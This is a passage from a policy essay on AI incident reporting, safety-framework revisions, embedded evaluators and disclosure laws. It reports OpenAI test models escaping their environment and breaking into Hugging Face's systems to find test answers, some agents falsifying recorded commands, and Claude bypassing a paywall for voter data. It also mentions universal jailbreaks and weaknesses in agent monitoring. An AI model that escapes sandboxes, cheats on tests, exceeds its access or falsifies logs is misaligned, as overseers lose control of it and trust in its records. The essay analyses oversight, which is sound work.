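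On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the attackers were two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not released. OpenAI had been testing their hacking abilities with some safeguards turned off, and they had left the test environment to look for the test answers on Hugging Face's systems.

*AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that people in the industry were calling for more details within days of the announcement. On 28 July, OpenAI added that its models had also used four accounts on four other online services during the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face had also "quietly updated" its post to clarify that the attack had compromised only a customer's program running on the cloud company Modal, not Modal itself.

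OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August, after an investigation that included outside evaluators. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had already listed questions that a useful incident report should answer. The table applies some of them to OpenAI's first announcement and its final report.

| Question | 21 July | 26 August |
|---|---|---|
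| What did the models reach? | Hugging Face's production systems | 41 Hugging Face servers, four private code repositories and parts of OpenAI's own systems |
| When did the attack happen, and when did the developer notice? | No dates | The models compromised Hugging Face on 11–13 July, and OpenAI traced the attack to them on 20 July |
| Had there been earlier warnings? | No answer | Yes, from May onwards |
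| How did the test differ from normal use? | OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards against hacking | The models also lacked ChatGPT's usual software and instructions |
| Why did the models do it? | They were fixated on solving the test | Some of their training had also rewarded cheating |
| What happened to the main model involved? | No answer | OpenAI stopped all work with it on 25 July |

The answer about earlier warnings is the most important addition. In late May, an OpenAI team saw models reach the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged the same series of tests, but the staff on duty decided not to stop them. In early July, OpenAI discovered that models had taken control of a piece of its internal software. It made repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, four days before the models broke into Hugging Face.

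Given these dates, a regulator should ask for more than better monitoring. OpenAI's monitoring had worked at least partly, so the company also needed clearer rules about who must stop a test and when. It has promised to set these rules, and it acknowledges that some of the early signs could have led to a faster response. The July announcement described the test environment as "highly isolated", which OpenAI intended but which had not been true in practice for weeks.

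OpenAI needed time to establish all this, so it would be unreasonable to demand a complete report within days. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring only a short notice at first when a full report would interfere with stopping the harm, and a thorough account later. The two OpenAI disclosures roughly fit this pattern.

The law does not appear to have required either disclosure. A California official told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Arnold and Llerena explain that state laws mostly require reports only after serious harm has occurred. The remaining category requires, among other things, that a model deceived its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. They object that it may take an investigation to establish this, when incident reports are supposed to supply the information for that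 investigation. A better trigger would be something the developer can observe immediately, such as a model gaining unauthorized access to a system.

A report should also include the affected party's account. *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization* (Curi and Isenstadt, October 2026) reported Anthropic's statement that Claude had done this on its own. According to *Claude AI accessed publicly available Georgia voter data, Anthropic confirms* (Compton, 2026), Georgia officials described the incident more mildly, saying that the data were publicly available and that Claude had not entered the voter registration system.

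Both accounts may be accurate, since a state can charge for data that anyone is allowed to buy. But a reader who saw only the first might imagine a stolen electoral roll, while one who saw only the second might miss that an AI system had ignored a restriction. A good report would state which records the model obtained, who else could have obtained them and on what terms. Public collections can help by keeping differing accounts together. The AI Incident Database lists the Hugging Face attack as incident 1604 and links to 12 reports about it, including those from both companies.

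## Keeping disclosures up to date

Most system cards describe a model as it was at release, but developers keep changing their models, safeguards and policies. They also replace models quickly. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) note in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models within one week around the start of September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May, only six weeks after Opus 4.7, with a new 244-page card, according to Mowshowitz's review *Claude Opus 4.8*.

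A model can also change without getting a new name. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares versions of GPT-5 from 15 August and 3 October 2025. On one set of factual questions, the later version answered 44% correctly, down from 46%, and made up answers to 52%, up from 49%. The differences are small, but a buyer who relied on the August figures would have had results for a different version from the one in use.

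OpenAI reports many such changes in separate documents. Its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, refers readers to two earlier cards for most of the safeguards. The company published its GPT-5.6 card on 9 July 2026, added a passage about automated attacks to it on 3 August, and then reported new safety results in *GPT-5.6 August Updates*. The county election office in the earlier example would have to keep up with all of these documents to know what its residents were using.

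### What a maintained record needs

A maintained record needs events that trigger an update, version numbers, an archive of old versions and an itemised list of changes.

The trigger for updating a disclosure should be something outsiders can observe. Google promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which is based on the work of the Midas Project, a watchdog group. Under that wording, Google decides what is meaningful. The trigger would be easier to date and check if the rule applied whenever a developer put a changed model behind an existing product name, or altered its system prompt or safeguards.

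Version numbers help only if each one refers to a single text. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) found nine cases in which a company had replaced a safety framework with an altered file under the same label or at the same address. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname. But Meta deleted the words "match or" from its framework's statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones. Two people citing version 1.1 could therefore be reading different rules. A digital fingerprint of each file, like the one in the visa lottery, would expose such substitutions.

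Anthropic's system cards show how an itemised list of changes helps readers notice and check revisions. A few days after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, the company changed a commitment about "all future models" to cover "all future frontier models". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model gives both wordings and explains that the second matches the original promise in the previous card. Readers can check that explanation, and without the list they would probably have missed the extra word. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 corrects a more serious error. The company had stated that it trained the model only on the public training questions of the ARC-AGI-1 test, but it had also used the public test questions. The reported scores came from a separate set that the model had not seen.

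Changes in measurement can also make earlier disclosures hard to check. OpenAI forecast how often GPT-5.5 would produce forbidden content, but by the time of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it had changed its method too much to compare those forecasts fairly with real use. It says it will prioritize such checks in future. Running the old and new methods side by side for one release would preserve the comparison.

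### Measuring silent revisions

Revisions matter most in safety frameworks, because these documents contain promises about future conduct. Zhu collected 43 versions of the frameworks of 12 developers, along with each developer's own account of what it had changed. For the seven developers that had issued more than one numbered or dated version, Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions.

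In the study, a commitment is any statement that binds the company to a practice, whether strongly ("must") or weakly ("may"). A change is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly it binds, what the company will disclose, or what happens as a result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn about the change.

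| Change | Company's account | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Meta stopped ruling out the release of a high-risk model and allowed it with safeguards | Gave the old and new rules | Announced |
| Microsoft moved from reviewing its framework every six months to at least every twelve | Mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" | Partly announced |
| OpenAI replaced a promise of continued access for outside researchers and governments with a discretionary clause on outside testing | No mention | Silent |

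An announced change is one whose direction the reader would learn. With a partly announced change, the reader would learn which commitment or group of commitments had changed, but not how. The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Suppose a company makes ten material changes, announces four, partly announces three and does not mention the other three. The strict rate is (3 + 3) ÷ 10 = 60%, and the lenient rate is 3 ÷ 10 = 30%.

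The real results are close to this example. The table covers the eight revisions for which the company published an account.

| Revision | Words in the account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 4,710 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 14,274 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 1,971 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 863 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
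| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 358 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 1,353 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | 291 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 2,139 | 24 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 64% | 30% |

Longer accounts were not clearly better. Anthropic wrote more than 14,000 words about version 3.0 but left two-thirds of the changes unannounced by the strict measure, while Google DeepMind announced about half of its latest changes in 358 words. Companies that listed more items tended to leave a smaller share of changes unannounced, but eight revisions are too few to establish this. Zhu also could not rule out chance as the reason for the difference between narrative accounts (70% unannounced by the strict measure) and itemised ones (61%).

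The table leaves out xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. The silent revision rates therefore exclude the company that explained least, along with its 88 material changes. Counting all 88 as silent would raise the overall rates to about 71% and 43%.

Zhu also found that, of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The frameworks as a whole did not necessarily weaken by that much, because the companies also added 173 commitments. With the additions included, those 230 changes made up a little under half of the total.

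By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Google DeepMind announced eight of the ten strengthenings in its latest revision and none of the six weakenings. Seven of the eight revisions showed the same tendency, though some contained only two or four strengthenings. By the lenient measure, the overall rates were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies seem about equally likely to mention the general area of either kind of change, but less likely to make the direction of the change clear when they weaken a commitment than when they strengthen one.

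The study's main weakness is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu. A Claude model assisted with the first pass, and Zhu, who had written the coding rules, settled the disputed cases. Every model that repeated the work was also a version of Claude, which is made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Two of these models classified changes as announced, partly announced or silent, and their agreement with Zhu's final labels was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

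The lenient rate is especially sensitive to judgement, falling from 53% to 30% when Zhu re-examined the disputed cases. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, and weakenings were still silent more often than strengthenings, so these findings are more robust. Both rates also depend on how finely the coder divides a document. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. No comparable figures exist for other industries, so it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high. The study measures what a reader could learn and doesn't establish whether anyone meant to hide a change.

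### Why a policy changed and what changed

Microsoft's full explanation for reviewing its framework less often was "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". This is a justification, because it gives a reason for the change. An enumeration would state that the longest gap between reviews rose from six months to twelve. Readers who see only the justification may find it reasonable without learning that the promise has become weaker.

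California requires developers to justify material changes, and the EU's code of practice calls for an explanation of how and why a framework has changed. Zhu argues that these are the wrong requirements because a company can meet both with a general description. Zhu proposes that developers also list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. The burden looks modest, since Anthropic would have needed 86 entries for version 3.0 of its framework, which could take up less space than the account it published.

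A redline is a marked-up version that shows every deletion and insertion. Anthropic has published one for five of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision. Zhu tested the value of a redline on the next revision, from 3.0 to 3.1, which contained five material changes. The redline marked all five, while Anthropic's written summaries alone left two unannounced under the strict measure.

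Redlines also have drawbacks. This one mixed the material changes with edits to dates and version numbers, and it did not state whether the two changes missing from the summaries made the policy stronger or weaker. Readers may also never open the redline. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article about the release of Claude Opus 4, now carries a clarification that Anthropic's version-history page did not highlight a change to its commitment on ASL-4, a higher level of safeguards, but that a redline linked from the page did discuss it. The best record would contain both a redline and a short list of the changes that matter.

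Comparing versions of a framework would not reveal a change in how the company interprets it. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without some safeguards that the Midas Project believed OpenAI's framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and clarified it in the model's safety report, where it wrote that the safeguards were needed only if the model could also work independently for long periods. When a company clarifies a rule in a safety report, it should also record the clarification alongside the rule.

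### Documents that arrive late

A complete record is of little use to people who had to make a decision before it was published. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April, a spokesperson said that the company had tested the model before release and that more safety information was "forthcoming", but Fortune (2025) found no card a week later. Google published a six-page card three weeks after the release and a longer report in late June.

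That August, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of breaking a promise it had made at an international summit in 2024 to report publicly on its models' risks. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that Google said it was keeping its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute had been among the testers. Google had initially released the model as a "preview". The lawmakers asked it to define deployment as the point when the public can first use a model, so that public previews would count. If the tests were finished before the release, as Google said, it could at least have published a summary of the results on the same day.

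OpenAI released deep research, a tool that carries out long web searches, in early 2025 and published its system card weeks later. It published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model.

Recent practice is mixed. In February 2026, Google released an upgraded "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 and told the Midas Project that existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied to it. Google later said it had also run further safety tests. Seven days after the upgrade, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all week, which is plausible but unproven. A version number on the product would have shown which model it used.

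Staged releases make it harder to define when a disclosure is late. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026 (Mills, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*, 2026). Its safety announcement, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), followed on 13 October, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) is also dated October. The partners needed the report during the small trial, though the public may not have. A rule could require developers to give the first outside users a short report and to publish the full one before general release.

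A card can also be published on time but omit something the company promised. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework under which it would assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of the cards for its major releases between then and mid-September contained the tiers. OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law and pointed to assessments published under an older framework. The Midas Project objects that the older framework does not cover loss of control. Readers could spot the omission only because OpenAI had specified in advance what it would report.

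### Disclosures that disappear

Companies sometimes stop publishing a figure. Wan and colleagues note that, besides the compute and electricity figures mentioned earlier, AI21 Labs had stopped disclosing its carbon emissions by the 2025 Transparency Index. The company's total score still rose from 25 points in 2023 to 66 in 2025, so a reader who looked only at the total would not have noticed. A maintained record would keep the row for a dropped item and mark it "no longer disclosed", with a date and a reason. The reason might be a good one, such as a security risk or an error in the original figure.

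Companies can also remove old versions of their disclosures. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework, written to meet legal requirements, and its change log lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Zhu found that the company had removed the first three from the website that hosts the document. According to the log, Anthropic revised its risk tiers in all four categories in March, for example, but nobody can now compare the old tiers with the new ones. Zhu had to get 14 files for the study from the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library of old web pages. It would be unwise to rely on such an archive for the only copy of a company's promises.

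### When a weaker promise may be an honest one

Frequent revision is not necessarily a bad sign, and a company that never revises its framework might have stopped reading it. Developers wrote the first frameworks before anyone had much experience with such rules, so some of the thresholds were bound to be wrong.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, makes a stronger version of this argument. Until version 3.0, the policy committed Anthropic to pause if a model crossed certain thresholds before the matching safeguards were ready. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky as saying that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not think Anthropic gave in to it. But if a rule gives people a motive to misjudge a test, a weaker rule that they apply honestly may be safer.

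Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, gave a different reason, telling TIME that the company could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". That may be a sound commercial judgement, but it does not show that the danger was smaller than Anthropic had thought. A change record should separate commercial reasons from new evidence about risk, because such evidence can justify a weaker safeguard in a way that pressure from rivals cannot.

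xAI's framework shows what else a reader would need. In August 2025, the company set a limit under which it would not deploy a model that lied at least half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit at 49%. In June 2026, xAI replaced the number with general criteria for acceptable risk and published no explanation.

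xAI may have learned that MASK was a poor test, or it may have expected its next model to fail. To tell which, a reader would need the old and new wording, the evidence against the test, and the date of the decision. The most revealing item would be the scores of xAI's current and forthcoming models under the old rule. If they all passed comfortably, the company gained little by dropping the limit, and its explanation would be easier to believe. If one had just failed, the company should have to show that it had doubts about the test before it saw the result.

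## Who sees the information and who checks it

Companies mainly give four reasons for keeping information private: publishing it would expose trade secrets, help attackers, let someone game a test, or overload readers. For example, a developer might say that publishing an unreleased model's scores would show rivals how far its work had progressed. Each can be a good reason to withhold information from the public, but a smaller audience can usually still receive it.

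### When secrecy is justified

The trade-secret objection is strongest for methods a rival could copy, such as the practice tasks a developer uses in reinforcement learning. It is weak for error rates and incident counts, which would not help anyone build a better model. Where the objection holds, an auditor or regulator can read the material in confidence, as the Court of Justice required when a credit agency withheld its method from CK.

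The auditor then has to protect the confidential information. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026). METR has still disclosed two security incidents. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing computers. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

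Information helps attackers most when it describes a weakness that still exists and that they would struggle to find themselves. An earlier paper on internal deployment by Charnock and colleagues describes how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their safety filters. The testers found several ways past them, including "universal jailbreaks", which defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, and the companies used the results to strengthen the filters. Publishing a working jailbreak would have helped criminals. Once a company has fixed the fault, it can usually say that testers succeeded and how often, so this objection to disclosure should be time-limited.

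Test questions may need to be kept from the developer. If a regulator published the 40 hacking tasks that its evaluator planned to repeat, the developer could train the model on them. The regulator and the evaluator need the tasks in advance, and vetted researchers could judge whether the tasks measure anything useful. There is already a precedent for vetting researchers in the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets them apply for internal data from the largest online platforms if they are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data.

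The risk of overloading readers is a poor reason to withhold information, because developers can arrange it for different readers. For example, a developer can put a short standard table in front of the full system card, so that deployers can read the table and auditors can read the rest.

Suppose a developer finds that one way of disguising a request gets 3% of forbidden questions about biological weapons past its filter. It could divide the information like this:

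| Recipient | What the developer provides | What the recipient can do |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The failure rate and the date of the repair | Compare developers and press for improvement |
| Deployers | The affected product versions and a temporary remedy | Protect their own users before the repair |
| Vetted researchers | Supervised access to the filter | Look for similar faults |
| Auditors | The disguise, the test records and the staff who dealt with the fault | Verify the failure rate and the repair |
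| Regulators | All of this, and when managers learned of the fault | Order a repair or penalise a delay |

Confidential disclosure can also fail without anyone outside noticing, for example if a regulator files the report unread. The public should therefore learn at least who received the information, when, and whether they were satisfied.

### What each kind of access can show

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access an auditor can have. An auditor with black-box access can only send requests to a model and study its answers. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and activations and train it further. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the model, such as its code, data, documents and internal test results.

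If a developer claims that its model cannot break into a hospital's network, an evaluator with black-box access can disprove the claim by getting the model to do it once. If the model fails every time, it may lack the ability, but it may also be holding back, or the evaluator may have given it poor tools.

An evaluator who has the weights can train the model on hacking tasks to see whether a hidden ability appears, or suppress the internal signals associated with recognising a test. These experiments give much better evidence of what the model could do if misused, but they don't show how the company supervises it. They also require access to the weights, which are the most valuable thing the company could lose.

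Documents and interviews provide different information. They might show, for example, that the developer's own staff got the model into a simulated hospital network in March and left the result out of the system card. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and spoken answers from key employees. But evaluators depend on the company to supply the right documents, and employees may be guarded in interviews, so it helps to compare what people say with what the systems do.

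METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how much an evaluator values the extra access. Before the model's release, METR (2026) tested it remotely, sent Anthropic a questionnaire and interviewed a researcher. It concluded that Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers. METR referred readers to another assessment, for which it had seen much more internal information, for its broader view of how far AI was automating research at Anthropic.

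### Seven choices in an embedded assessment

An embedded assessment combines these kinds of access by letting outside evaluators work with roughly the access an employee has, usually in the developer's offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues make the fullest case for it in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). They argue that some risks depend on a company's live systems, which change constantly, and that outsiders would struggle to verify that a copy made for remote testing matched the original. Working onsite can also protect secrets better than remote testing, because evaluators can use the company's computers under supervision and take little away.

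The paper sets out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator have to settle.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do the evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents, limits on what those agents can reach, and whether models behave as intended | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | All three, with the same access as the company's own risk assessors |
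| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after set events, or unannounced | If they cannot stay continuously, on a schedule and after serious events |
| On what terms? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agreed in advance, with reasons for any refusal of access |
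| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about serious problems? | No set person, a senior safety employee, the board, or the government | The senior employee, then the board, and eventually the government if the problem remains unresolved |

The timing of an evaluation affects its result as well as its cost. A developer that chooses when to invite evaluators may wait until it expects good results. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives staff time to prepare, whereas an unannounced visit is more likely to show normal conditions. International nuclear inspectors and British food inspectors make unannounced visits. At an AI company, such visits could disrupt expensive training runs, and evaluators might arrive before anyone has arranged their access.

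Continuous assessment avoids most of these problems and lets evaluators confirm that a repair still works months later. But people who share an office for a year may become reluctant to embarrass each other. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators or having colleagues outside the company review their findings. Rotation is hard because few people have the skills, and each newcomer has to learn the company's systems.

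The paper also considers an exit clause, which would let a developer withdraw before publication as long as the public was told the purpose and dates of the review. This might persuade a nervous company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the findings that matter most. A bare notice that an independent review took place might also reassure people without good reason.

### The first two assessments

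In March 2026, one METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The researcher found several previously unknown weaknesses, including one that METR called "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed one problem within a day, but METR's public account describes no procedure for handling a refusal to fix one.

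The second assessment followed the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI in July and August to investigate why its models had behaved as they did. They planned to spend two days onsite but spent six, because drafts of their report raised new questions and OpenAI agreed to further visits.

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and 1.2 million message-board entries to examine, far too much for a few people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. These were often unreliable and used about $400,000 of computing credits. The investigators estimated that the records were missing about 10% of the activity of the agents under investigation. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, those agents had used tricks that made the recorded commands and results differ from what had happened.

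OpenAI did not let the investigators query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They could read what the agents had done, but could not rerun the model under changed conditions to test an explanation. This seriously limits an investigation into motives, but matters less for establishing what happened, since the transcripts and OpenAI's own report provide separate evidence.

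Charnock and colleagues treat the two engagements as proof that embedded assessments are feasible and useful. The engagements do show feasibility, but the evidence of usefulness is weaker because it comes from two short reviews that the evaluators themselves reported. Even so, finding and fixing an unknown fault in three weeks is a good result for one person's work.

### What has been put in place since

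Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give an embedded team ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and permissions like those of the company's internal risk assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

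Anthropic began carrying out its promise within weeks. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access.

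Six people are many more than one, but Anthropic's engineers still produce more than six can follow by a wide margin, especially now that AI writes much of the company's code. The team will have to choose what to look at. Readers will need to know who made that choice, because a careful report on a harmless part of the company would be of little use.

### Who controls the report

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications. It can still redact information from them, and this difference mattered in November.

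METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

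Anthropic's reason is plausible, because rivals would want details of how a company uses AI to speed up research, and a faster race could be dangerous. But readers have METR's conclusions without most of the evidence behind them. They cannot tell whether they would have interpreted that evidence the same way, and METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

Redaction mattered less in METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all shared non-public information about their internal AI agents. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A developer can also be allowed to edit an evaluator's text, which gives it more control than redaction alone. METR drafted the system card's summary of its Mythos 5.2 evaluation, Anthropic then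 had the opportunity to edit the draft, and METR approved the final version.

Amodei has proposed narrower grounds for redaction. A company could remove information that is sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged, or confidential to someone else, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. This is better than a right to redact anything non-public, although "commercially sensitive" could cover a great deal. The limits would be easier to enforce if a regulator or another evaluator compared the full text with the published one and reported whether each deletion met the agreed grounds.

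### Who pays and who chooses

Readers who cannot see the evidence have to rely on the evaluator's independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to withdraw.

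METR has nevertheless contradicted Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A captured evaluator would probably not have published either finding. Still, METR's independence has not yet faced its hardest test, because neither finding forced Anthropic to delay a profitable product.

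METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, and reported in August that it had raised funding commitments of about $71 million in six months. But AI companies have given METR access to their models, and free tokens to run them, for its evaluations, research and engineering. An evaluator that relies on this for its everyday research could lose it by offending the developer.

Accenture's position is harder to defend. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity to evaluate frontier AI. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it, and acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding this work. Readers should know how much of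 Accenture's evaluation business depends on Anthropic's money before they rely on its conclusions, even if its staff do excellent technical work.

### Inspectors with legal authority

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US regulator, keeps examiners permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

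The main difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiner or tell the examiner to leave. This makes industry funding less of a problem. Banks fund most of the Comptroller's budget through compulsory fees, but no bank can reduce its fee by asking for a friendlier examiner. An AI company that selects its evaluator, negotiates the access and can end the arrangement has influence over the evaluator even if it pays nothing.

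Bank examiners keep most of their findings confidential, so the public learns less from them than from METR. They can also fail to use their authority. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had identified problems at the bank but had not done enough to make it fix them quickly.

California has started to address how AI evaluators are selected. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that Governor Gavin Newsom signed laws in September to create a registry of AI evaluators and set standards for the organisations that employ them. More than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed a letter supporting such standards.

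A bill introduced on 7 December would go further. *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, 2026) would have the state assign embedded evaluators to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, so Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer pick their own examiners. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026) describes the bill as SB 53 with "embedded evaluators and actual enforcement", and supports it provided that lawmakers fix its technical faults. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that a draft federal law, not yet formally introduced, could override parts of the bill.

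### Channels that do not need the company's consent

Employees see more of a company than even a permanent evaluator does, and they may know about a problem before there is any document for an evaluator to request. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people protected. The final text covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It might not cover an engineer in another department who discovers a cover-up, or an embedded evaluator, who works for someone else. The ASSURE Act would strengthen these protections.

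Charnock and colleagues want agreements with evaluators to preserve the right to report serious dangers to the authorities, without retaliation from the developer or the evaluator's own employer. Protection from the employer matters because an evaluation organisation that fears losing its access has a reason to silence its own staff.

Without a safe way to report, an employee may have to choose between silence and resignation. By early October 2026, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and publicly called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026). Robinson was unusually well placed to judge, and the resignation is a good reason for a regulator to ask questions. But outsiders cannot settle the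 disagreement from two general statements. A protected report could have given a regulator dates, names and records to check.

Outside researchers need a different kind of protection. Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot, but a researcher who tries to defeat its safeguards may break the terms of service, and the company can close the account or threaten to sue. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and co-authors proposed a "safe harbour", a promise by companies not to punish good-faith research. Such promises are already common in computer security, and the US government's cybersecurity agency recommends that organisations treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorised.

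A company that makes such a promise still writes the policy and decides what counts as good faith. A law could protect researchers whether or not the company agreed, as long as they avoided harming users and gave the developer time to fix a fault before publishing it. These researchers would not see the internal records available to METR's team at Anthropic, but they could choose their own questions and publish the answers without redactions.

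## Disclosure laws, their enforcement and their effects

METR's team works at Anthropic by invitation, which the company could withdraw. A law can require disclosure even if a company is unwilling. The European Union and three American states have passed such laws for general-purpose or frontier models. The laws impose similar duties but differ considerably in who checks a company's disclosures and in the penalties for false or missing ones.

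### The main duties

The table compares the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act as amended in March 2026, and Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
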